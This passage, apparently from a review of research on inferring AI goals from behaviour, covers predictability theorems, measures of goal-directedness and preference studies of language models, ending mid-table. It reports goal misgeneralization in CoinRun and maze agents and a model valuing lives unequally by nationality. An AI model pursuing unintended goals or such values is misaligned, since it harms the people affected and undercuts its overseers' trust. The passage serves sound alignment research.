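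### When the goal is known but the beliefs are not

Even if we know what a system wants and assume that it is rational, we may still be unable to predict what it will do. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, proved this for systems that act as if they have a *world model*, meaning a set of beliefs about what causes what. They make three main assumptions:

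- **Known utility.** The observer can see the quantity $Y$ that the system is trying to maximize, which lies between 0 and 1.
- **Optimality.** The system chooses the decision with the highest expected $Y$ according to its world model.
- **Grounding.** In the training environment, the system is right about the effects of each decision. In symbols, $\hat P_d(V) = P_d(V)$ for every decision $d$, where $V$ is the set of observed variables, $\hat P$ is what the model predicts and $P$ is what really happens.

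They then consider a new environment in which something forces a variable $Z$ to take the value $z$. They call the system *weakly predictable* if the observer can rule out at least one of its possible decisions. Their Theorem 1 gives the exact condition in terms of three numbers from the training data. For a decision $d$ and a context $c$, let $q_d$ be the probability of seeing that context together with $Z=z$, let $m_d$ be the average of $Y$ in those cases, and let $u_d$ be the probability that $Z$ has some other value. The observer can rule out a decision $d^*$ in the context $c$ exactly when there is another decision $d$ for which

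$$\frac{m_d\,q_d}{q_d+u_d} \;>\; \frac{m_{d^*}\,q_{d^*}+u_{d^*}}{q_{d^*}+u_{d^*}}$$

The first fraction is the lowest value the system could assign to $d$, given its training data. The second is the highest value it could assign to $d^*$. If the first is greater than the second, the system will not choose $d^*$. Training doesn't show how the cases counted in $u_d$ and $u_{d^*}$ would turn out if $Z$ were forced to be $z$, so the first fraction assumes that they all turn out badly and the second that they all turn out well.

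Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. The outcome $Y$ is 1 if the patient does well and 0 otherwise, and $Z$, a measure of blood pressure, is also 0 or 1. Patients come in five equally common types, which neither the AI nor the observer can tell apart. The hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes $Z$ at 1. Each pair of numbers below gives the outcomes of treatments 0 and 1, in that order.

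| Patient type | Usual $Z$ | Outcomes in training | Outcomes with $Z$ fixed at 1, first model | Outcomes with $Z$ fixed at 1, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

Both world models fit everything that happened in training, where treatment 1 was better on average. They also make the same predictions for patients of types 1 and 4, for whom the second drug changes nothing. They differ on the other three types, whom nobody has observed with $Z$ at 1. An AI with the first model expects treatment 0 to succeed in 20 per cent of cases and treatment 1 in 80 per cent, so it chooses treatment 1. An AI with the second model expects treatment 0 to succeed in 80 per cent of cases and treatment 1 in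 40 per cent, so it chooses treatment 0.

Theorem 1 confirms that the observer cannot predict the choice. There is no separate context in this example, so both denominators equal 1. The lowest possible value of treatment 1 is 0.4, because patients of types 1 and 4 did well on it and make up 40 per cent of the total. The highest possible value of treatment 0 is 0.8, which is 0.2 for type 4 plus 0.6 for the three types that nobody has observed. The first value minus the second is $0.4 - 0.8 = -0.4$. The lowest possible value of treatment 0 minus the highest possible value of treatment 1 is $0.2 - 1 = -0.8$. Both differences are negative, so the observer can rule out neither treatment.

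The result would be different if $Z$ were already 1 for most patients, say 90 per cent. Suppose also that 80 per cent of all patients had $Z$ at 1 and did well on treatment 1, compared with 20 per cent for treatment 0. The lowest possible value of treatment 1 would be 0.8 and the highest possible value of treatment 0 would be 0.3, so the observer could be sure that the AI would not choose treatment 0. Behaviour is therefore a better guide when the new environment resembles common situations in the old one. But if the AI learns that the causes of $Z$ have changed and not how, the observer cannot rule out any decision, however much training data there is.

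Both versions of the medical AI have the same goal, and the observer knows what it is. They act differently only because their beliefs differ. Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI that pursues its own substitute for $Y$. If the substitute is satisfied in at least 90 per cent of the cases in which the patient does well, the two differences could be as low as −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the substitute relates to $Y$, both could be as low as −1, so she can infer nothing about the AI's choice from the training data.

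### Underdetermination or indeterminacy

All of these proofs establish underdetermination. Whether any of the ambiguities is also indeterminacy depends on what other facts there are.

For the medical AI, there is clearly a further fact, because the hospital could assign it patients who take the second drug and see which treatment it chooses. The same is true of the slippery doorway and of Amin and Singh's experimental unidentifiability, since the competing rewards would lead to different behaviour somewhere.

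Differences of scale are at the other extreme. Amin and Singh say that rewards which produce the same behaviour in every environment are just different ways of writing down the same incentives. This resembles Davidson's comparison with Fahrenheit and Celsius, and gives us no reason to think that the robot's goal lacks definite content. Potential shaping is similar as long as the discount factor stays fixed, although saying that a robot hates the door seems quite different from saying that it wants to get there.

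Armstrong and Mindermann's result is the most plausible route to indeterminacy, because their competing explanations predict the same behaviour in every possible situation. But indeterminacy follows only if nothing besides behaviour and simplicity can determine what an agent wants. Their discussion of Alice's algorithm suggests that something else can, since her two programs differ in ways that seem relevant to what she wants. A teleosemanticist would say that the agent's history also helps determine what it wants.

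An interpretationist can also reject the assumption without looking inside the agent. For Davidson and Lewis, having a desire partly means behaving in ways that make sense in light of it. A robot that hates the door and always drives to it would not meet this condition. On their view, the preference for rational explanations is part of the concept of a goal rather than an extra guess about the robot. This excludes the perverse planner but not the robot that wants to drive north at every moment, because that robot is perfectly rational.

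For engineers, the more pressing issue is whether trained networks satisfy the assumptions that make goals identifiable. One assumption is that the agent acts optimally, which is often false outside training. When Shah and colleagues turned their agent's view upside down, it got stuck, and an observer who assumed it was acting optimally would have concluded that it wanted to be there. The proofs that combine several environments also assume that the agent pursues the same reward in all of them. This is doubtful for language models that divide money equally under one prompt and keep more for themselves under another.

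A further difficulty for Amin and Singh's procedure is that an agent can act optimally in a new environment only if it can predict what its actions will do there. A robot with fixed weights may be unable to detect that engineers have moved the reward sensor or rearranged the corridor. They could train it in the new corridor until it performs well, but training changes the weights, so the goal they then measured might not be the one it had before. Language models are easier to test in this respect, because an experimenter can describe a new situation in the prompt without changing any weights. She still has to check that the model has interpreted the description correctly before she treats its choice as evidence of its goal.

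## Formal measures of goal-directedness

Even if behaviour fits many goals equally well, we can still ask whether a system is pursuing any goal. A ball rolling downhill and a dog running home both end up somewhere predictable, but only the dog seems to be trying to get there. *Goal-directedness* is the degree to which behaviour is well described as pursuing some goal, and researchers have proposed several ways to measure it numerically. Most start from Dennett's idea that we may attribute a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Such a measure might let us identify the red-door robot's goal by scoring each candidate and picking the one with the highest score.

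### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of describing a system. A *device* description specifies which outputs follow which inputs. An *agent* description names a goal and predicts that the system will mostly choose the actions that best achieve it. A falling stone is easier to predict as a device. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if the temperature is below the setting" is about as simple as "keep the temperature close to the setting". The network that picks moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, only reacts to the current position, but "it wants to win at Go" is a far shorter description of it than one that lists its weights.

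Bayes' rule turns this comparison into a probability. Let $M_g$ be the probability of the observed actions, averaged over a set of possible agents, and let $M_d$ be the same average over a set of possible devices. If we start with even odds, then

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{actions}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

The agents can make mistakes. Each takes a best action with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and the calculation averages over every value of $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 1.

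Orseau and colleagues tested whether the movements of a triangle on a grid with four coloured balloons fitted an agent or a device better. They considered four possible agents, one for each balloon. The devices could react only to the triangle's last move and the kind of cell in front of it, which still allowed more than $10^{14}$ different fixed rules. Some movements fitted the agents better and others fitted the devices better. The triangle could switch between balloons and still count as an agent, as long as it switched rarely.

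Suppose the robot can only drive north or south, and it drives north nine times in a row. An agent that wants to reach the north end would do this with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^9$, which averages to 1/10 over $\varepsilon$. A device with one rule for the whole corridor has some unknown tendency to drive north, and averaging over that tendency also gives 1/10. The probability that the robot is an agent is therefore 1/2, which makes it a borderline case, like the thermostat.

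Suppose the robot must make nine left-or-right choices in a winding corridor, three in each of three kinds of situation. If it always chooses correctly, the agent description still gives a probability of 1/10. A device needs a separate rule for each kind of situation, which gives $(1/4)^3 = 1/64$. The probability that the robot is an agent rises to about 0.86, because one goal explains choices that would otherwise take three rules.

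We can also include three separate agents whose goals are "this door", "any red thing" and "the north end". All three give the same probability to everything the robot does during training, so this behavior doesn't change their relative odds. Observers could become almost certain that the robot is an agent and learn nothing about which of these goals it has.

The verdict also depends on how the observer weighs the hypotheses. Orseau and colleagues consider favouring shorter programs. But any agent can be turned into a device by adding a fixed-length program that works out what the agent would do, so the device description is longer by at most the length of that program. If the observer also penalizes devices for computing time, almost everything may look like an agent, because the agents' planning time is not penalized. Orseau and colleagues suggest correcting for this by penalizing complicated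 goals more heavily. They accept that the resulting probability is subjective.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) proposed *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). It measures how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. A *utility function* represents the goal by assigning a number to each outcome.

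In their example, a mouse can see whether some cheese is to its left or right, and it moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. Its utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The calculation has three steps:

- **Make predictions.** For each level of success that a mouse could have, find the most random behaviour that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond its goal and how well it does.
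- **Choose the best one.** Here, the best prediction is that the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's actual moves is $0.8\log 0.8 + 0.2\log 0.2 \approx -0.50$.
- **Compare it with chance.** A coin toss would give $\log\frac{1}{2} \approx -0.69$, so the mouse's score is $-0.50 - (-0.69) = 0.19$.

A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, or $\log 2$. These are natural logarithms, and the unit is called a nat. In general, the score of a policy $\pi$ for a utility function $U$ is

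$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U} \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \left(\log \pi'(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \frac{1}{|A|}\right)\right]$$

Here $\Pi_U$ is the set of predictions from the first step, and $|A|$ is the number of available actions. When there is only one decision, each prediction gives an action a probability proportional to $e^{\beta u}$, where $u$ is the action's expected utility. The number $\beta$ represents how rational the system is. At $\beta=0$ the system acts at random, and as $\beta$ grows, it takes the best action more reliably.

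MacDermott and colleagues proved that multiplying every utility by the same nonzero number doesn't change the score. The score is zero for random behaviour and highest when the system's policy is uniquely best or uniquely worst, so a mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69. They suggest that anyone who finds this odd could make the score negative for policies that do worse than chance.

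### Scoring the red-door robot

Suppose the robot starts five steps from each end of its corridor, and a run lasts five steps. At each step it can drive north or south, and it always drives north. Let the utility for each candidate goal be how close the robot is to that goal's target when the run ends.

With the door in its usual place at the north end, driving north every time is the only optimal policy for both "the red door" and "the north end". The robot scores $\log 2$ per step for each goal, or about 3.47 nats for the whole run. Random behaviour would produce five northward steps only once in 32 runs on average, so the result is strong evidence against it, but it gives us no reason to prefer one goal to the other.

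The engineers can then move the door to the south end and compute the scores again. The table shows the score per step if the robot keeps driving north.

| Where the door is | Score for "the red door" | Score for "the north end" |
|---|---|---|
| North end in every run | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| South end in every run | 0.69 (−0.69 with the minus sign) | 0.69 |
| North end in half the runs, south end in the other half | 0 | 0.69 |

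The second row is surprising because the basic measure gives a robot that ends up as far from the door as possible the same score as one that goes straight to it. Adding the minus sign solves the problem. So does testing the robot with the door in both places, because MEG then uses the same value of $\beta$ to predict all the runs. If the robot goes towards the door half the time and away from it half the time, the door's position doesn't help predict where it will go, so its score for "the red door" is zero.

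The result also depends on how we write down the goal. Suppose the utility is 1 if the robot reaches the door and 0 otherwise, and the door is always at the south end. Of the 32 possible routes, 31 miss the door. The door hypothesis fits best if it predicts that the robot will avoid the door, but that still leaves those 31 routes equally likely. The score for the whole run is therefore $\log(32/31)$, or about 0.03 nats, compared with 3.47 when the utility depended on distance. Both utility functions are reasonable ways to represent wanting to reach the door.

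"This door" and "any red thing" still have the same score in every row, because the door is the only red thing in the corridor. The engineers can use MEG to summarize an experiment's results, but they have to design an experiment in which the candidate goals predict different behavior.

### When the goal is unknown

If researchers don't know what a system might be pursuing, they can calculate MEG for a whole class of utility functions and take the highest score. The result depends heavily on the class. If it includes utility functions that simply reward whatever the system does, every policy that always responds the same way to a given situation gets the maximum score. One of the last section's degenerate explanations of the robot, that it wants to drive north at every moment, relies on a utility function of this kind.

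MacDermott and colleagues guard against this by letting researchers restrict the utility function to variables other than the system's own actions, such as the states of its environment. They point out that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it outputs wouldn't be very informative, because that text is its action. But the restriction helps less if the states amount to a record of the actions. For example, if the utility can depend on where the robot is at each moment, one can fit a utility function to any fixed route it takes. MacDermott and colleagues mention penalizing complex utility functions as an alternative.

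"Measuring Goal-Directedness" tested both versions of MEG in CliffWorld, a small grid in which an agent tries to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes blows it towards the edge. One experiment replaced more and more of an optimal policy's actions with random ones. The highest score found for any utility function fell from 26.1 to about 0.1 as the share of random actions rose from 10 to 90 per cent. Another experiment enlarged the goal from one square to four and scored the optimal policy for each size.

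| Number of goal squares | Score for the actual goal | Highest score found for any goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The highest score should never be lower than the score for the actual goal, but it is lower in the first row. The method uses a neural network to search for the best utility function, and the search can miss it.

As the goal became larger, the score for the actual goal mostly fell, because more policies would have done well. The highest score found stayed about the same. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal containing only those squares predicted its route better than the goal it was optimal for.

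A high MEG score for a narrow goal does not establish that a system has that goal. Suppose a room has four exits, two of them red and equally close, and a robot always uses the red exit on the left. For the goal of reaching any red exit, the best prediction gives each red exit a probability of 1/2, so the score is $\log\frac{1}{2} - \log\frac{1}{4} \approx 0.69$. For the goal of reaching the left red exit, the score is $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. The narrower goal scores higher even if the robot wants any red exit and simply has a habit of turning left when two are equally good.

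MEG also doesn't reliably distinguish means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if a system's actions affect an outcome only through certain intermediate variables, its highest score for goals about those variables is at least as high as its highest score for goals about the outcome. In the training corridor, the robot affects its reward only by changing its position, so even if it wanted the reward, some goal about its position would score at least as well. Researchers who only want to detect goal-directedness can therefore do so without tracing an action's effects into the distant future, but a high score doesn't show what the system ultimately wants.

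### Comparing a policy with random ones

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, wanted a measure that would be easier to compute for large systems. They consider two ways of producing a policy at random. The first is to pick any policy, with equal probability for each. The second is to pick a random reward function and then find a policy that is optimal, or nearly optimal, for it. Their measure of goal-directedness is how much more likely the second method is to produce the policy in question:

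$$G(\pi_0) = \frac{P(\pi_0 \mid \text{random reward})}{P(\pi_0 \mid \text{random policy})}$$

For example, an environment with ten states and four actions has $4^{10}$, or about a million, policies that always take the same action in the same state. If a policy is the optimal one for 1 in 100,000 reward functions, its goal-directedness is about 10.5.

It is infeasible to count all the reward functions in a realistic environment, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to predict which of two methods produced a policy. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of policies from each method and assigns probability $p$ to the random-reward method, then $G = p/(1-p)$. They also define a version that uses *sparse* rewards, which are close to zero in most situations. They expect a policy that does well on sparse rewards to plan further ahead.

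The classifier was tested on 10,000 small random environments. The most useful clue was whether a policy settled permanently in one state. Policies optimized for some reward did this less often, and they tended to pass through states with more possible next states. But the classifier couldn't reliably distinguish policies trained on sparse rewards from those trained on ordinary ones. In environments with less structure, the optimal policies for random rewards varied so much that they were hard to tell from random policies.

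Xu and Rivera also tried a version of this on Llama 2, a language model. They fine-tuned copies of it on mathematics problems, some using the model's errors on every word-piece and others using its errors on only one or ten randomly chosen word-pieces. A classifier applied to the models' internal activity then ranked them in the expected order, even when the models had trained on a different set of problems. The amount of feedback therefore left a detectable trace. It is much less clear that the trace is goal-directedness, since a model that learns from one word-piece at a time isn't obviously pursuing anything more than one that learns from all of them. Rajcic and Søgaard are sceptical of such classifiers, partly because their own could not identify from networks' weights which of two tasks the networks had learned.

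Xu and Rivera's ratio measures how goal-directed a policy is without identifying its goal. The ratio is higher for a policy that is optimal for more reward functions, so a policy can score as highly goal-directed because many goals fit it. MEG, by contrast, gives a lower score for a goal that many policies would achieve. Random behaviour isn't goal-directed on either measure, but the two measures can rank two competent policies differently.

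### How much of its ability a language model uses

Doing badly at a task can reflect a lack of ability or a lack of effort. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as how fully a model uses its abilities to pursue a goal it has been given:

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{full}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

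Each $R$ is an average result on the task. $R_{\text{actual}}$ is what the model achieves, $R_{\text{random}}$ is what random choices would achieve, and $R_{\text{full}}$ is what the model would achieve if it fully used its abilities.

Everitt and colleagues used a simulated world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. A model could measure any block as often as it liked, but the measurements were unreliable, with a typical error of about 10 per cent. There were four main tasks:

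| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Build the tallest possible tower from two blocks | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive Effort | Divide blocks of known heights into two towers as equal as possible | Thinking of arrangements, working out their heights and choosing the best |
| Plan and Execute | Do the same and build the towers, despite distractions and some actions going wrong | The same three, and building a given arrangement |
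| Combined | Do all of this without knowing the heights | All five |

To estimate $R_{\text{full}}$ for the first task, they asked the model to measure a single block and recorded its error. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. If random towers average 15 cm, the simulated builder's 17.5 cm and the model's 17 cm, the model's score is $(17-15)/(17.5-15) = 0.8$. A model that was worse at measuring could build shorter towers and still score 1 if it did as well as its measurements allowed.

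In spring 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The main differences were:

- **Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash** had the highest scores. Both seemed to fall slightly short of full goal-directedness on Information Gathering and the Combined task, but by so little that it could have been chance.
- **Gemini 1.5 Pro** was the next closest. In one run of the Combined task, it measured each block once, remarked that it should probably take more measurements, and then started building anyway.
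- **GPT-4 and GPT-4o** were almost perfect at building a given arrangement when that was all they had to do. They did no better than other models on Plan and Execute, so their scores for that task were lower.

Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Everitt and colleagues checked whether long conversations were confusing the models. The three Gemini models usually did better when guided through the same steps one at a time in an equally long conversation, so length was not the main explanation. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results on Information Gathering, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

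Newer models have since replaced these, so the rankings are mainly of historical interest. The more lasting finding is that the models came in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and in a similar order when ranked by how many measurements each took of a single block. This suggests that the measure captures a fairly stable property of a model.

The measure scores a model against the goal given in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the model to keep its answers short or finish quickly, which would conflict with measuring the blocks carefully. A low score could therefore mean that the model is pursuing its assigned goal half-heartedly or that it is pursuing another goal effectively. A high score is also ambiguous, because a model whose goal is a tall tower and one whose goal is to please the person who asked for it would both measure the blocks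 carefully.

### Missing cheese, a black hole and two mice

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that measures like MEG have several problems. In their first example, a mouse wanders around a maze that contains no cheese. No route is better than any other for getting cheese, so every route is optimal, and they say that random wandering becomes indistinguishable from pursuing cheese. They acknowledge that MEG gives this mouse a score of zero, but object that zero is also the highest possible score in this maze, so all behaviours count as equally directed towards cheese.

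This is a reasonable result for a measure of evidence, because if nothing the mouse does can affect whether it gets cheese, its movements don't show whether it wants any. But the example exposes a different weakness, which is that MEG scores the mouse against the actual maze rather than the one it believes it is in. A mouse that methodically searches every corner may well be looking for cheese that it wrongly believes is there. Researchers could get around this by including mazes that do contain cheese, just as they could test the robot with its door in different places.

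In the second example, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse falls into it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard say that whether MEG handles this case depends on what counts as affecting the outcome, since the mouse's choices could lead to different states with the same utility. But the score is zero either way, because when every policy has the same expected utility, the most random policy that achieves it is choosing at random. The score could be positive only if the utility function distinguished between ways of falling in, and that would be a different goal.

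The third example has two mice that can see each other's moves. If each mouse's choice depends on the other's, the causal diagram contains a loop, and MEG's mathematics doesn't allow loops. Methods from game theory can deal with some of these cases, but the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Bluffing is another problem, because a mouse that moves away from the cheese may have a poor sense of smell or may be trying to mislead the other.

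The problem is mainly practical and doesn't suggest that the mice have no goals. If each mouse reacts to the other's previous move, there is no loop, and we can treat one mouse's habits as part of the other's environment. The resulting score would apply only when the mouse is with that companion. This is a serious limitation for AI agents that work with people and with each other, because their companions keep changing.

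Rajcic and Søgaard's most damaging objection is still that one can always add another condition to a description of the mouse's goal. MEG can't distinguish between two descriptions if the added condition holds in every test. When the descriptions do make different predictions, MEG may favor the narrower one because of a mere habit, as with the robot that always used the left exit. Researchers can test any particular condition by varying it, for example by offering the mouse a different cheese, but they can't test every condition, because the possible conditions are endless.

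### Whether a score can be objective

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that any of these measures can be objective. In their view, a score describes how well a system fits a researcher's chosen model, not a property of the system itself. They don't think such measures are useless, but they would rather observe how goal-directed behaviour develops in realistic multi-agent simulations.

MacDermott and colleagues accept much of this. They say that MEG depends heavily on the choice of variables, and that a low score may only mean that researchers didn't think to measure what the system cares about. *The Veto Variable* (2026) answers the worry about interpretation by pointing out that such measures make the interpretation explicit and relative to candidate objectives. This seems right, although deciding which goals to test is still subjective. Two researchers who agree on the environment, the available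 actions and the utility function will both get 0.19 for the mouse, whatever their own views about it.

Choosing which goals to test for is harder with language models than with animals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are reasonable guesses at what an animal wants, but that it is uncertain which drives, if any, to attribute to a language model. If researchers leave out the right goal, they may still get a high score for something that usually accompanies it.

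More recent work does not remove this difficulty. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a test by Chiappetta and Mahari that uses ideas from American case law and philosophy to grade AI systems on several aspects of intention. One aspect is purpose. A system at the lowest level of purpose only reacts, one at the next level can restate a goal but is easy to redirect, and one at the level above that can keep to a goal within a single context. These levels describe how firmly a system holds to a goal, and a system could reach any of them with any of several goals that recommend the same behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural tests with a search for representations of the goal inside the model, partly because purely behavioural measures have weaknesses.

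Engineers can therefore use a formal measure to test how well a proposed goal predicts what their robot does, but the highest score only identifies the best of the proposals they tried. That score doesn't show that the robot's goal has the proposed content, or any determinate content. If two proposals have the same score, the engineers need to find a situation in which those goals would lead the robot to different places.

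## Behavioural tests that separate candidate goals

To find out whether their robot pursues doors or red things, the engineers could put a red crate at one end of a corridor and a blue door at the other, and watch where it goes.

Bayes' rule shows how much they learn from this:

$$\frac{P(\text{red}\mid\text{behaviour})}{P(\text{door}\mid\text{behaviour})}=\frac{P(\text{behaviour}\mid\text{red})}{P(\text{behaviour}\mid\text{door})}\times\frac{P(\text{red})}{P(\text{door})}$$

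In the training corridor, both goals predict the same behaviour, so the first fraction on the right is 1 and the odds never change. In the new corridor, if the robot goes to the wrong end one time in ten whichever goal it has, each trip to the crate multiplies the odds in favour of red by 0.9/0.1, or 9, and three trips in a row multiply them by 729. These trips don't change the odds between red surfaces and red camera images, because both goals predict a trip to the crate.

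The test works only if the robot stays competent in the new corridor. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues define *goal misgeneralization* as a failure in which a system remains capable in a new setting but pursues something other than what training rewarded. They formalize this using Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices. The system must earn little reward, but assuming it has some goal must still predict its movements better than assuming it has a fixed set of reactions. They checked the definition on simulated movements in a 20-by-20 grid. The probability that the mover was an agent was 0.9999 when it went straight to its target's former location, and 0.07 when it wandered at random until it happened to cross a familiar route.

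### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known test of this kind uses CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies and earns points only for reaching a coin, which is worth 10. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels where the coin was always against the right-hand wall. When they tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place, the agents still dodged the enemies but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

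An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it quite often, so experimenters need to know how often this happens. In a follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with the standard training collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, while a program that only moved or jumped to the right at random collected it in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent's small advantage could easily come from having learned to avoid monsters and lava.

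When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, or about 2,000 out of 100,000, the agents became much better at pursuing it in the test levels, and more random levels helped further. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each level could cope with coins placed anywhere. In both cases the coin was no longer always at the end of the level during training, so an agent that ran past it lost reward.

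In a less encouraging experiment, a simulated mouse learned to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. When the experimenters let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner, the mouse still navigated by location until the region was quite large. Evidently no fixed number of exceptions is enough to remove an unintended goal.

### Testing finer distinctions

Placing the coin at random ruled it out as the agent's goal, but the goal could still have been either running right or reaching the wall. To test which, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. An agent trying to reach the wall should have stopped there or come back to it, but this one ran straight through all 114 times it got that far. We can therefore be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate of stopping is below 3 per cent.

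It was less clear which goal to assign to the system as a whole, because it had two parts. The *actor* chooses the moves. The *critic* estimates how much reward is still to come, and training uses these estimates to improve the actor. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was touching the wall and had not yet passed it, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. So the actor's behaviour fits "run right", while the critic's estimates fit "reach the wall". Assigning a single goal to the system therefore requires choosing between the two parts. The actor is the better choice for predicting behaviour, since after training it picks the moves without using the critic.

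The wall test also doesn't distinguish between some other candidate goals. An agent that runs right may be aiming to move right on the screen or to get away from its starting point, and both goals produce the same behaviour in every level that starts on the left. Starting the agent at the right-hand end could separate these two, but other pairs would remain. As the proofs about inverse reinforcement learning would lead us to expect, each test rules out only some of the candidates.

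Sometimes an agent follows neither of two candidate goals consistently. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Colour mattered more than shape, but we can't tell from the percentage alone whether the other 11 per cent were mistakes or showed a weaker attraction to the shape.

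Another agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When the experimenters made them plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to collect the pictures of its keys shown in the corner of the screen. "Open chests" is a bad description of this agent. "Collect keys" is better, but the pictures were not keys in the maze. The agent may have been pursuing key-shaped images all along, or it may have mistaken the pictures for keys, the same ambiguity as with the red filter over the robot's camera. Langosco and colleagues say that it collected as many keys as possible "while sometimes visiting chests", which sounds more like a summary of habits than a goal.

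### Asking language models what they prefer

With a language model, an experimenter can describe a choice in words instead of building a maze. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, put such choices to 23 models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed each model two outcomes at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They usually asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the options.

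The next step was to see whether a single scale could account for the answers. Each outcome $x$ gets an average utility $m_x$ and a variance $v_x$, and the probability that the model chooses $x$ over $y$ is

$$\Pr(x\text{ over }y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m_x-m_y}{\sqrt{v_x+v_y}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. If two outcomes are 1 apart on the scale and each has a variance of 0.5, the language model should choose the higher one 84 per cent of the time.

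This scale fitted larger models better than smaller ones. Larger models also produced fewer cycles, in which a model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the rate for the largest models was below 1 per cent. The rankings for GPT-4o and its smaller version were much the same in seven languages, when the questions contained typing errors, when the options had different labels and after long stretches of unrelated programming text. When the largest models could answer freely, for example when asked which painting they would save from a museum fire, they named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

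Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve of the form $U(N) = a\ln N + b$ to the utility GPT-4o assigned to $N$ lives from each country. They calculated from the curves that the model would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They conclude that value systems have already emerged in language models.

The consistency is good evidence that the answers are not just noise, but weaker evidence of what the preferences are about. If a language model, which has no use for a kayak, prefers one to ten dollars, the preference might be about kayaks, what most people would like, or which answer suits a helpful assistant. Each of these could produce a ranking without cycles. Swapping the order of the options also hides one kind of inconsistency. A model that always answers "A" picks each outcome half the time, so the analysis would record it as indifferent between them, although it is following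 a rule about letters.

### Whether preferred outcomes work as incentives

A desire in Stalnaker's sense requires a disposition to act, so a ranking of outcomes is not enough. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) looked for this disposition with a test like the one in *Do LLMs Have Desires?*. They used seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. They first had each model choose between outcomes, such as saving the lives of people of different nationalities or adopting different policies. The rankings they fitted to these choices predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting.

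Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations, supposedly for a competition. The prompt said that if the piece won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. In one version the outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three language models judged 8,400 such pairs of pieces without seeing the outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman also ran comparisons in which the prompts differed in other ways.

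| First prompt | Second prompt | Judges preferred the first piece | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high | Outcome the model ranks low | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Urges the model to do its best | Does not | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" | Calls the model "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | No stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

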